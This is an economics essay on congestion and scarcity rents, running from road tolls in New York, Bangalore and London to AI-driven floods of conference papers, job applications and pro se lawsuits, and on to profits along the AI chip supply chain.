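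In July 2026, Streetsblog's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo Traffic* covered an advocacy report that predicted more congestion from robotaxis. Streetsblog and the organisation behind the report share a parent company. Waymo replied that its cars' driving without passengers in California was decreasing and that they were a small fraction of ride-hailing vehicles. The California figures partly support the company. Empty miles fell from 5.1 per trip at the start to about 2.8 at the end of 2025, mostly because cars in a larger fleet are closer to their next passengers. But the share of miles driven with a passenger levelled off at 55 to 57 per cent in mid-2025.

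None of these figures measures the effect on other drivers' speed, which will depend on how many rides there are and what they replace. Abdelhalim finds that Waymo's trips in California grew by an average of about 15 per cent a month up to the end of 2025. The cars carried an average of only 1.4 passengers per trip, so shared rides are not yet making up for the empty miles.

### How far roads resemble other bottlenecks

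Roads are a useful guide to the effects of AI in other industries where access is free and each user slows the others. When AI makes a service in such an industry easier to use, people use it more, the added delays cancel part of the gain, and people who did not adopt AI can end up worse off. Adding capacity helps, but new users may fill it, and much of the benefit may go to owners of assets that better access makes more valuable.

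The comparison with roads fails when somebody sells the scarce input. If AI companies want more chips than a manufacturer can make, the manufacturer can raise its price and collect as income the gains that drivers would lose to delay. The elasticity of 1 can't be assumed for AI either, because it measures how much driving Americans added when governments built more interstate lanes, most of them toll-free. Demand for AI could respond much more or much less.

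In one respect, the problem may be worse with AI agents than on roads. Driving takes up a person's time, which limits traffic even where roads are free to use. The chauffeurs in Sacramento removed that limit, and 85 per cent of the additional trips had no member of the household in the car. An AI agent that fills in applications or books appointments removes the same limit, and it doesn't need fuel or a car to send another request.

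## What congestion charges do with the value of a scarce road

A congestion charge is a price for using a crowded facility, set to reduce crowding. Drivers then pay money for scarce road space instead of losing time, and somebody receives that money. In 1969 the economist William Vickrey worked out how much of the lost time a charge could turn into revenue. His model has one road with a fixed capacity, much like the dock, and drivers who choose when to travel.

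### A rush hour with 6,000 drivers

Suppose N = 6,000 identical drivers all want to reach work at nine o'clock, and the only road can take s = 3,000 cars an hour. The rush must last two hours, so nearly everyone arrives early or late. Each hour early costs a driver b = $10, each hour late costs g = $40, and each hour in the queue costs $20. *The Bottleneck Model* (Small, 2015), a review of the research that followed Vickrey, reports that simulations typically use these proportions.

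Every trip must cost the same in the end, because otherwise some drivers would switch to a cheaper time. The first driver meets no queue and loses only by being early, and the last loses only by being late. If the rush starts E hours before nine and ends L hours after it, then bE = gL and E + L = N/s. Together these give the cost of a trip:

cost = dN/s, where d = bg/(b + g)

Here d is $8, so each trip costs $16. The first car gets through at 7:24 and the last at 9:24. The driver who arrives exactly at nine has queued for 48 minutes, which also costs $16.

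The trips cost $96,000 in total, and half of that is queuing. The queuing cost per driver climbs steadily from zero to $16 and then falls back to zero, so it averages $8, or $48,000 for all drivers. The other $48,000 is the cost of arriving at the wrong time. No toll can remove that part, because 6,000 cars cannot all get through at nine.

The formula does not include the value of time in the queue. Suppose a driverless car makes waiting less unpleasant, so that an hour in the queue costs $15 instead of $20. Drivers who want to arrive at nine will tolerate a longer wait, and their queue grows from 48 minutes to 64. Each trip still costs $16, so waiting uses up the whole gain from the automation, as at the full dock with free access. This holds as long as an hour in the queue costs more than an hour of being early.

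The ideal toll replaces the queue with a price that changes by the minute. It rises by $10 an hour from zero at 7:24 to $16 at nine, then falls by $40 an hour and reaches zero at 9:24. At each moment the toll equals the value of the time drivers used to lose in the queue, so they arrive at the same times as before but no longer leave early to wait. The driver who arrives at nine leaves home 48 minutes later than before and pays $16. The road carries as many cars as before, the queue disappears, and the toll raises $48,000. Small points out that a casual observer, seeing no congestion, might wrongly conclude that the road no longer needs a toll.

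### Who gains from the toll revenue

Before anyone spends the revenue, drivers are no better or worse off, since each trip still costs $16. The charge turns $48,000 of waste into $48,000 of income, and whoever receives the revenue receives the gain. If the city shares it equally among the drivers, the net cost of a trip falls to $8. If the city spends it on trains, train passengers gain instead. If a private company owns the road and keeps the toll, the company gets the whole gain.

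The toll also halves the net benefit of widening the road. Doubling capacity to 6,000 cars an hour halves the cost of a trip to $8, which saves drivers $48,000 with or without the toll. But with the toll, revenue falls from $48,000 to $24,000, so the net benefit is only $24,000. A city that expands a free road before trying a toll may therefore pay for capacity it would not need with a toll.

But not all toll revenue is scarcity rent. If capacity can grow at a constant cost and the city builds the right amount, an ideal toll raises just enough to pay for the road. In the example, 3,000 cars an hour is the right capacity if room for one more car an hour costs $16 a day. The road then costs $48,000 a day, which is exactly what the toll raises. The revenue is pure rent only where the city cannot add lanes, or where it paid for them long ago.

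### When drivers value their time differently

Identical drivers all break even under the ideal toll, but real drivers differ. Suppose an hour in the queue costs half of them $20 and the other half $40, while being early or late costs everyone the same as before. Without a toll, the $40 group travels at the edges of the rush and the $20 group travels in the middle. The queue builds more slowly, so a trip costs each driver in the $20 group only $12. These drivers get better arrival times at a low cost because they are more willing to wait. A toll removes that advantage, and each of them loses $4.

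The result changes if the drivers whose time is worth more also lose twice as much as the others by arriving early or late. Without a toll, everyone faces the same queue and the two groups mix. With a toll, the drivers whose time is worth more pay to travel in the middle of the rush, and the others move to the edges, where the toll is low. The drivers in the first group each gain $8, and the others break even.

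| What differs | Cost of an hour in the queue | Trip without toll | Trip with ideal toll | After an equal refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queuing only | $20 | $12 | $16 | $8 |
| Queuing only | $40 | $16 | $16 | $8 |
| Queuing, being early and being late | $20 | $16 | $16 | $6 |
| Queuing, being early and being late | $40 | $32 | $24 | $14 |

In both cases, drivers who place a low value on their time gain nothing without a refund, and an equal refund makes everyone better off. Other mixtures of drivers give different results. Small describes simulations by van den Berg and Verhoef in which preferences vary continuously and a majority of drivers gain even if they get none of the revenue back.

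The value people place on their time also depends on more than their income. A cleaner who would lose a shift by being late may value saving 20 minutes more than a lawyer with a flexible morning does. On highways with toll lanes beside free ones, drivers can pay only when they are in a hurry. In *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?*, Cook and Li (2023) find that even drivers who seldom use such lanes can benefit from having the option.

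### One price for most of the day

Few cities change the toll minute by minute. Most charge a flat price for long periods, which gives drivers no reason to choose a different time within the period. If the 6,000 drivers had no alternative to the road, a flat $9 toll would add $9 to every trip without shortening the queue.

A flat toll works by reducing the number of people who drive. Suppose a train journey costs each traveller $20 in fare, time and discomfort. If driving costs $16, everyone drives. With the $9 toll, people switch to the train until driving also costs $20, including the toll, which leaves 4,125 cars on the road.

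| | No toll | Ideal toll | Flat $9 toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 6,000 | 6,000 | 4,125 |
| Train passengers | 0 | 0 | 1,875 |
| Cost per traveller, including any toll | $16 | $16 | $20 |
| Cost of queuing | $48,000 | $0 | $22,700 |
| Toll revenue | $0 | $48,000 | $37,100 |
| Total gain | – | $48,000 | $13,100 |

The flat toll makes every traveller $4 worse off before the city spends the revenue. Because it eliminates only about half of the queue, people who keep driving save time worth less than the toll they pay. How the city uses the money matters more than under the ideal toll, since travellers have a loss to recover.

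The example understates how well flat tolls can work, because it assumes everyone wants to arrive at the same moment. In *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing*, Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub (2026) let preferred arrival times vary and include public transport as an alternative. In their simulations, a flat toll set to maximise revenue raises roughly 80 to 90 per cent as much as the best time-varying toll, and total costs are 8 to 25 per cent above the lowest achievable. In conditions like New York's, where many people can switch to the subway, the flat toll raises about 97 per cent as much. The gap in total cost can be much wider where public transport is a poor substitute for driving.

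### New York's $9 charge

On 5 January 2025, New York became the first American city to charge vehicles for entering its centre. A car pays $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak hours, which run from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekends. The overnight price is 75 per cent lower. Taxis pay $0.75 a trip and ride-hailing cars $1.50. Low-income drivers can get half off after their first ten trips in a month.

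In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) estimate the charge's effect on speed using Google Maps data and a method called a generalised synthetic control. They use data from the months before the charge to estimate how New York's speeds moved with those in Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore. They then use the other cities' later speeds to predict what New York's would have been without the charge. The estimated effect is the difference between New York's actual and predicted speeds.

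Speeds in the zone rose 18 per cent in the first two months, from 8.2 to 9.7 miles an hour. But most cities were also faster in January and February than in the preceding months, so the first version of *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025) put the charge's effect on speeds at 15 per cent. With data up to June 2025, the estimate is 11 per cent. The researchers find little effect on air quality, consumer spending or the number of visitors.

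Traffic also sped up outside the zone, especially on roads that many drivers use to reach it. Planners had not been sure it would, because drivers might have crowded other roads to avoid the toll. Cook and colleagues valued the time saved in a set of early slides, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*. They assumed an hour is worth $40 to every driver and left out any benefit from the revenue.

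| Private car trips | Trips a day | Hours saved a day | Average toll | Drivers' gain a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priced | 274,000 | 12,780 | $7.90 | −$1.7 million |
| Unpriced | 27.3 million | 89,930 | $0 | $3.6 million |

Drivers on priced trips pay a toll of nearly $8 and save less than three minutes on average, which is worth about $1.90 if their time is worth $40 an hour. The table covers only trips that people still make, so it leaves out the loss to anyone who stopped driving into the zone. Taxi and ride-hailing passengers do better, saving about two minutes on a priced trip for an average charge of $1, so they gain if they value their time at more than $31 an hour. Some economists consider this charge too low, since a taxi trip probably causes as much congestion as a private one.

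The revised paper supports the same division. Cook and colleagues report in its abstract that drivers gain at least $14.3 million a week in total, after paying the toll but before any use of the revenue. People driving to the zone gain only if their time is worth more than $153 an hour. For all drivers together, the break-even value is at most $21 an hour. A Bloomberg CityLab article by David Zipper gives the hours behind these figures. It is reprinted in SMCTA's *Correspondence as of February 13, 2026* (2026), a collection of letters to a Californian transport authority. Drivers to Manhattan save about 83,000 hours a week, or three minutes a trip, while drivers who never enter the zone save more than 461,000 hours a week, or eight seconds a trip.

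At $40 an hour, eight seconds is worth about nine cents. Nearly all of drivers' gain is the sum of hundreds of millions of such savings, each of which few people would notice. The total is therefore sensitive to small errors in the predicted speeds outside Manhattan, and to whether a few seconds are worth a proportional share of an hour. The estimate for the zone is more reliable because the change there is much larger.

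Other measurements show smaller gains, even within the zone. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway and collects the toll, reported that speeds rose 4 per cent on weekdays and 6.2 per cent on weekends, according to Trains' *New York, MTA say first year of congestion pricing is a success*. O'Shaughnessy's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* finds from taxi and Uber data that speeds were barely higher than a year earlier. Speeds in the area had been falling by about 5 per cent a year since the start of 2022, so holding them steady was an improvement, but that trend explains only part of the gap between no change and 11 per cent. Some of the early effect may have faded after June 2025, when the Google data end.

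The effect on businesses is also harder to measure than the effect on traffic. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) argues that a comparison city may not share Manhattan's daily peaks, and that comparing New York's boroughs with each other can even reverse the apparent effect, because the charge changes activity in all of them. It estimates that the charge reorganised activity in the zone rather than reducing it, and did so unevenly across income groups.

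One clear benefit went to ambulance patients, who were not driving. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1.6 million emergency medical incidents to compare the change in ambulance travel times just south of 60th Street with the change just north of it. Passenger traffic near the boundary fell by roughly 21 per cent, and ambulances' total travel time fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5 to 6 per cent. The fire department had also begun to require crews to use the nearest hospital, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. But that rule applied on both sides of 60th Street, so it should not explain the difference between them.

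### Where New York's revenue goes

O'Shaughnessy estimates that drivers and passengers paid about $700 million in the first year, a quarter of it through taxi and Uber surcharges. After expenses, the MTA was receiving nearly $50 million a month. Trains reports that the authority expected to net more than $550 million for the year, above its original projection of $500 million. Vickrey's model leaves out the cost of collecting the toll, which is the difference between what people paid and what the MTA kept. Designing and building the system probably cost about another $700 million.

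State law reserves the revenue for public transport. The MTA borrows against it, and *Congestion Relief makes for better transit* (MTA, 2026) puts the funding for the agency's 2020–2024 investment plan at $15 billion. In October 2026, work began on a $1.9 billion subway project that relies partly on the toll (Knapp, *Work begins on $1.9 billion NYC subway upgrade*, 2026). The project is the largest replacement of signals and track in the MTA's history, and some of the equipment being replaced dates from the 1930s.

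Most of the income from Manhattan's scarce road space is therefore due to be spent on subway passengers, but many will wait years for the improvements. Passengers will get the full value of that money only if the projects are worth what they cost. A New Jersey driver who pays the toll and never takes the subway gets faster journeys but little from the new signals. That driver could still gain if better trains persuaded others to leave their cars at home.

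The division of gains creates a political problem. The losers notice the $9 they pay, while most winners save a few seconds and may not connect the saving with the charge. Only 29 per cent of New York residents supported the charge in December 2024. In Stockholm, support for a similar charge rose from 36 per cent before it began to 66 per cent a year after. Nessen (2026), in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*, reports that a federal judge ruled against the Trump administration's attempt to end New York's charge. In November 2026 the same administration offered $100 million in grants for traffic schemes in other large cities, including congestion charges.

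### Why charges would achieve little in Bangalore

Heavy traffic doesn't guarantee that a charge will produce a large gain. Gabriel Kreindler tested this in Bangalore, where commuters in the study spent an average of 1.5 hours a day driving at about 14 kilometres an hour. As Kreindler explains in IGC's *Congestion pricing to solve peak-hour traffic jams?*, 497 drivers installed a phone app that recorded their trips and deducted charges from a prepaid account. The drivers kept whatever remained, so the charges cost them real money. Some charges depended on departure time, and others were a flat fee for crossing a small area that drivers could avoid by taking a longer route.

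Drivers set out four to six minutes earlier in the morning when leaving near the peak cost more, and they took the longer route more often when they faced an area fee. Kreindler estimates from these choices that a typical commuter would leave an hour earlier to save about 15 minutes of driving.

Kreindler then used the GPS records to measure how much drivers delay one another. A half-hour trip at the peak adds around 17 minutes to other drivers' combined driving time. In a simulation of the whole city, the best possible peak-hour charges make traffic only 2 to 6 per cent faster. Once the cost of travelling at less convenient times is subtracted, commuters gain 0.5 per cent of the cost of their trips, or about 8 US cents a day each. In the published version, *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing* (2024), Kreindler attributes this small gain mainly to the way delay rises with traffic.

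In Bangalore, each extra vehicle adds about the same delay whether the road is quiet or busy. The table shows the effect of a charge that moves 100 cars out of the peak hour on two hypothetical roads, each with 1,200 cars in the peak hour and 800 in the hour before. Delay per car rises in proportion to traffic on one road and with the fourth power of traffic on the other, as in the formula planners often use. On both roads, each car loses 20 minutes when there are 1,000 cars an hour.

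| | Delay proportional to traffic | Delay rising with the fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| Total delay before, in minutes | 41,600 | 56,320 |
| Total delay after, in minutes | 40,400 | 44,020 |
| Minutes saved per car moved | 12 | 123 |

If leaving an hour early is as bad for a driver as losing 15 minutes, moving these cars does more harm than good on the road with proportional delay, but produces a large gain on the road where delay rises more steeply. A smaller charge could still help on the road with proportional delay, but even the best result there is modest, however congested the road is.

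In New York, a similar drop in traffic raised speeds more on some roads than on others. After the congestion charge began, traffic density fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but speeds rose by over five miles an hour more on the bridge, where traffic had been at a level where a few cars make a large difference. Speeds on Los Angeles highways seem to be even more sensitive to traffic. NCST's *Evaluating Alternative Strategies for Traffic Reduction in Los Angeles* estimates that the best peak toll, 33 cents a mile, would more than double highway speeds while reducing peak driving by only 10 per cent.

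The slope of the delay curve probably explains only part of the difference between the cities. Kreindler's simulation lets commuters change when they travel, but not give up a trip or take a bus. In a model of New York, Hierons finds that people's choice of transport accounts for much of the gain from congestion charges. An experiment in Bangalore that also allowed for changes in how people travel might find a larger benefit. The two estimates also cover different people, since most of New York's measured gain comes from trips that are not subject to the toll.

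### What happened to house prices in London

A charge also affects the value of land nearby. London has charged drivers to enter its centre since 2003. It extended the zone west into Kensington, Chelsea and Westminster in 2007 and removed the extension in 2011. Homes on either side of the boundary are otherwise similar, so comparing their prices can show what buyers would pay for quieter streets.

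Tang's *Traffic Externalities and Housing Prices* estimates that home prices in the western extension rose by 3.68 per cent relative to those within a kilometre outside it. FinChannel (2016) reports that the research covered more than 500,000 sales near the boundary and that the increase was as much as £30,000 a home in some areas. A later draft, *The Cost of Traffic* (2017), concludes that buyers will pay up to 4 per cent more for a 10 per cent cut in traffic.

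London's public authorities collected the charge. People who already owned homes in the area gained from the quieter streets, much as homeowners gain from a new highway to a village where nobody can build.

Home buyers were paying for more than faster journeys. *Accident Externality of Driving* (Tang and Van Ommeren, 2020) estimates that the charge reduced traffic in central London by 9.4 per cent. But *Central London congestion returns to pre-charging levels* (Thomas, 2008) reports that by August 2008 congestion was back to its level before the charge, even though traffic was still lower. Less noise, cleaner air and easier parking can raise the value of a home even if the cars outside move no faster.

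The same comparison will be harder in New York. The state approved the charge in 2019, nearly six years before it began, and *A Price to Enter* (2025) notes that house prices can respond to a transport change before it takes effect. A study that starts in January 2025 could miss much of the response.

Property owners do not always gain. After Singapore raised its road charges in November 2010, retail property inside the charging areas lost 19 per cent of its value relative to retail property outside, according to a study in What Works Growth's *Congestion charging Evidence review*. Homes and offices showed no significant change. Shops inside the charging areas may have lost customers who used to come by car, which would have reduced the rent they were willing to pay.

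## Queues at free bottlenecks that AI has made busier

London and New York charge drivers for scarce road space, but scientific reviewers, employers and judges mostly charge little or nothing for their attention. AI has made that attention much easier to ask for.

Suppose a foundation awards 100 grants of $10,000 each and charges nothing to apply. Writing an application takes $2,000 worth of the applicant's time, and reading one costs the foundation $100. If every application has the same chance, people keep applying until that chance is worth only $2,000, which happens at 500 applications, when one in five succeeds. AI then cuts the cost of writing to $500, so the number of applications rises to 2,000 and one in twenty succeeds.

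Applicants spend $1 million in total both before and after AI, which is the full value of the grants. Each applicant saves $1,500 per application, but the extra applications from everyone else lower the chance of success enough to cancel the saving. This is the same dissipation as in the line of trucks at the dock, and it adds a loss, because reading the applications now costs $200,000 instead of $50,000. If the foundation can't spend more than $50,000 on reading, applicants must wait longer or each application gets a quarter of the attention. Less careful reading improves the odds for weak applications, which attracts more of them.

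The saving disappears completely only because the example has an unlimited supply of equally good applicants. If few people are eligible, they keep part of the saving.

### Papers for scientific conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where committees of researchers choose among the submissions. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 conferences. In November 2026, the public list for STOC 2027 contained 1,665. With 99 committee members, that is about 17 papers per member instead of 8, and each paper usually needs several readers. Some papers may drop out, because STOC treats any without an accompanying video as withdrawn.

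STOC attributes the pressure to AI tools that make it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, received 50 and 66 per cent more submissions for 2027 than for 2026. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000.

AI is probably not the only cause. ICLR points out that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI could do a substantial part of the work, and that competition for jobs pushes researchers to publish more. Steady growth doesn't explain STOC well, because submissions there had been flat. But STOC 2027 is part of a larger gathering of computing conferences, which may have attracted some authors. AI may also be helping researchers produce more good results, and submission counts alone can't show how much each cause contributed.

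For 2027, STOC allows each author at most five submissions and requires every paper to be public and accompanied by a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Reviewers will see the authors' names, whereas STOC's *General Information* for an earlier edition specified double-blind review. The committee had considered a forecast of 1,200 to 1,600 submissions reasonable, but the total was higher despite the cap. The cap restrains prolific authors but doesn't limit growth from more people submitting one paper each.

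The new rules may help researchers who already have a reputation, because a reviewer with little time may give a famous author the benefit of the doubt. STOC wants names on papers so that authors stand behind their work and so that it is easier to find reviewers without a conflict of interest. The video could keep out researchers who prove good theorems but explain them badly, since STOC lets reviewers reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

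ICLR limits authors to 20 papers each, a cap that fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors would have exceeded the year before. A second limit, which affects more people, allows each author only one paper on which none of its authors qualifies as a reviewer. About a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no qualified author. A newcomer with two papers therefore needs an established co-author for one of them. The organisers admit that this encourages "gift authorships", in which established researchers put their names on work they did not do. Because their names are now scarce, these researchers can gain credit for other people's research.

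### Job applications

People sent 45 per cent more job applications on LinkedIn in 2025 than a year earlier, according to a figure quoted in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025). Many observers think generative AI is a major reason. The best evidence on how this affects selection comes from Freelancer.com, a platform where workers bid for short, mostly remote jobs.

A tailored cover letter helps an employer only if good workers are more likely to write one. Suppose 50 people bid for a job and ten of them would do it well. If eight of those ten send a tailored letter, and so do eight of the other forty, half the tailored letters come from good workers. Once AI lets all 50 send one, only a fifth of the tailored letters come from good workers. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, find that employers on the platform were willing to pay considerably more for workers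 with tailored applications before large language models (LLMs) arrived, but not afterwards.

Cui and her coauthors study a Freelancer.com tool, introduced in April 2023, that writes a tailored letter with one click. They have eight months of data on about 5 million letters in two job categories, where the average job attracted 51 bids. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so they compare changes in those workers' results with changes in everyone else's.

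Access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by about 5 per cent, though this estimate is fragile. Workers who had previously written less tailored letters improved most. But across the market, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who still tailored their own lost some of their advantage. Cui and colleagues find no change in total hiring or wages, as one would expect if workers were competing for the same jobs.

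Employers relied more on evidence that is harder to fake. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which the platform bases on past jobs, rose by 22 per cent. This shift favours established workers over newcomers, who have no score and have lost one of their few ways to stand out. Contacts and references could serve the same purpose in ordinary hiring, but the study covers only short contracts over a few months in 2023.

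Freelancer.com can also earn money from this competition, even if employers hire no more people, because workers may buy more bids to keep up with one another. It gives free members six bids a month, sells 50 for $4.99 and 100 for $8.95, and includes the AI tool only in plans costing $8.95 or more.

### Lawsuits without a lawyer

American federal courts provide some of the best data on a public service under the same pressure. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines civil cases in which at least one side has no lawyer, excluding those brought by prisoners. These cases rose from about 23,000 a year between 2005 and 2022 to 41,490 in the 2025 financial year, and their share of all cases rose from 11 to 16.8 per cent. Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs without lawyers, mostly in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing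 the complaint. The share barely changed in complex areas such as patents.

The share of these cases that end within 180 days has not changed, even though Congress fixes the number of federal judges and current guidance forbids them to draft opinions with AI. But each case now involves more paperwork. Entries in the court record during the first 180 days rose from 16.9 to 23.3 per case for people without a lawyer, and from 18.2 to 22.5 in cases where both sides have one. The number of cases also rose, so by the second quarter of 2025 the average court had 158 per cent more entries from cases without a lawyer.

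More paperwork has not noticeably improved results. Among cases without a lawyer that ended within 180 days, people still won fewer than 1 per cent outright, and judges dismissed 63 per cent, compared with 60 per cent before. Judges may be working longer, using spare time or giving each document less attention, but the court records do not show which. Defendants bear some of the burden too. Shah and Levy warn that federal agencies could develop a backlog if suing them becomes cheap but responding does not.

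*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares recent complaints by people without a lawyer that show signs of AI drafting with those that don't. Those with signs of AI drafting contain more citations, but judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. People with weaker cases may be more likely to use AI, so the gap does not prove that using AI made dismissal more likely.

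State courts, which hear nearly all American cases, may be under more pressure. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties.

### People whom the old cost kept out

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to treating people without lawyers as a burden. People who could neither write a complaint nor pay someone else to write one used to be unable to sue, whatever the merits of their case. Unlike grant applicants, plaintiffs compete only for the judge's time, because one plaintiff's victory does not reduce another's chance of winning.

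Some of the new plaintiffs seem to gain. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements among cases that ended within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. If a settlement usually gives the plaintiff something, several hundred more people a quarter are getting something from the courts. Cohen-Sasson's AI-drafted complaints also came disproportionately from first-time plaintiffs, which counts against the idea that habitual litigants are just suing more often. But in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy considers it unclear whether people are receiving more justice or only entering court more often, because outright wins remain so rare.

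Georgetown Law also disputes that AI caused the increase. Filings began rising in 2021, household debts were growing, and the largest jump came in 2025, when federal agencies were withdrawing from consumer and civil-rights enforcement. Hardship could explain why the increase is concentrated in simple cases, since people facing foreclosure are less likely to be able to afford a lawyer than people who own patents. AI-writing detectors can also make mistakes, and even a correct detection doesn't show that the person would have stayed out of court without AI.

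Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. AI probably played some role, since the increase reached all but six states and became steep after capable AI tools appeared. But if hardship explains much of it, a higher filing fee would mainly hurt people who are already in trouble.

Conferences face a similar risk of excluding good newcomers. Some papers submitted to ICLR 2026 had no author qualified to review. The conference rejected a quarter of these papers without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate for papers by committee members. But ICLR calls many of them excellent, so banning them would have kept out good research.

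### Fees, quotas, effort, lotteries and AI reviewers

The foundation could respond to the 2,000 applications in several ways. The table assumes that all applications are equally good, so it shows what happens to costs but not whether the best projects win.

| | Applications | Spent on applying | Spent on reading | Applicants' gain | Fee income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 500 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
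| After AI, no remedy | 2,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Fee of $1,500 | 500 | $250,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $750,000 |
| Quota of 500 | 500 | $250,000 | $50,000 | $750,000 | $0 |
| Extra task costing $1,500 | 500 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Lottery for 500 chances to apply | 500 | $250,000 | $50,000 | $750,000 | $0 |
| Lottery among finished applications, 500 read | 2,000 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
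| AI cuts reading to $25 each | 2,000 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |

A fee turns wasted effort into income, as a toll does with time spent in a queue, and the foundation could use the $750,000 to fund 75 more grants. But a fee also selects people partly by their ability to pay. Federal courts already charge $405 to file a case, about twice the median fee in state courts, and filings nearly doubled anyway. A fee high enough to stop the growth could deter someone with a good claim for a small sum.

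A quota leaves the gain with the people who are allowed to apply. It treats rich and poor alike if the organisers can tell applicants apart and stop them from trading slots. ICLR's problem with gift authorship shows how a slot can come to have a price even when nobody officially sells it. Freelancer.com openly sells larger quotas.

Requiring extra effort wastes the most, unless the task is easier for people whose work is good. STOC's video might meet that condition, because someone who understands a proof can explain it much more quickly than someone who has to learn it first. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must appear and give the talk. This still takes honest authors considerable time. If each of the 1,665 papers comes with a 25-minute video, authors will record nearly 700 hours of video that reviewers don't have to watch.

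If the foundation holds a lottery among finished applications, it saves its own time, but applicants still write 1,500 applications that nobody reads. A lottery for the right to apply avoids that waste, but strong projects are as likely to be excluded as weak ones. It works best where reviewers can't reliably tell strong projects from weak ones.

None of these remedies lets reviewers judge more applications well, but AI assistance could. STOC makes submissions public partly so that reviewers can use LLMs without breaching confidentiality, and asks them to use these tools to support their own judgement rather than replace it. ICLR distinguishes between a paper's correctness, which is mostly objective but can take enormous work to check, and its significance, which is a matter of taste. AI may speed up checking correctness much more than judging significance, which would then become the narrower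 bottleneck.

Faster reading also does not create more grants or jobs. In the table, AI reduces the foundation's costs, but applicants still spend $1 million competing for the same 100 grants. In court the benefit could be larger, because a judge with more time could recognise more valid claims.

Conferences can also recruit reviewers from the people who submit papers. SPLASH, a programming conference, requires at least one senior author of each paper to register as a reserve reviewer unless exempt. Reviewing capacity then grows with submissions. But the burden is heaviest for groups with few senior members, and the rule may again make an established co-author valuable.

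Courts have no such reserve. Shah and Levy suggest letting federal judges use AI, sending simple cases to magistrate judges or lower courts, or creating a new court that sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI. Letting judges use AI would widen the bottleneck if it helped them decide more cases without making more mistakes. Sending cases to a lower court that is already full would only move the queue to that court.

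## Chips, memory, electricity and land: who earns the scarcity income from AI

A company that wants more chips, memory, electricity or land for AI has to outbid other buyers, whereas extra demand for the attention of judges and scientific reviewers leads to queues because they don't sell it. Part of each dollar spent on an AI application goes to the model's developer, which pays some of it to the cloud company that runs the model. Some of that money then reaches the chip designer, the factories that make chips and memory, the power station and the owner of the site.

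The table gives the latest quarterly results for four companies along this chain, Anthropic, Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the South Korean memory maker SK hynix. Anthropic's results come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and Nvidia's come from its own release. TSMC's revenue comes from *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026), and its margin from *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期* (张). SK hynix's results come from *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026).

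| Company | What it sells | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI models | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
| Nvidia | AI chips of its own design | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | $46.7 billion | $27.4 billion | 59% |
| SK hynix | Memory | $78.8 billion | $62.8 billion | 80% |

The hardware companies are far more profitable than the model developer, but not all of their profit is scarcity rent, the part that would disappear if supply could expand at once. Company accounts don't separate this rent from the rest of the profit. Some of the rest is the ordinary return investors need before they will pay for a factory, and some is a payment for innovation, which a company earns while its product is better than its rivals'.

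Application sellers are at the other end of the chain, and most are private and publish no accounts. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to run for one more customer, but the seller of an AI application pays its model supplier for every use. The Wall Street Journal reported that in early 2023 Microsoft was losing an average of more than $20 a month per user on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant priced at $10 a month. Models have become much cheaper since then, but rivals can buy the same ones, so a seller with no data or customer base of its own has little to protect its margin.

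### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, according to the amended IPO prospectus it filed on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which it says costs "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations.

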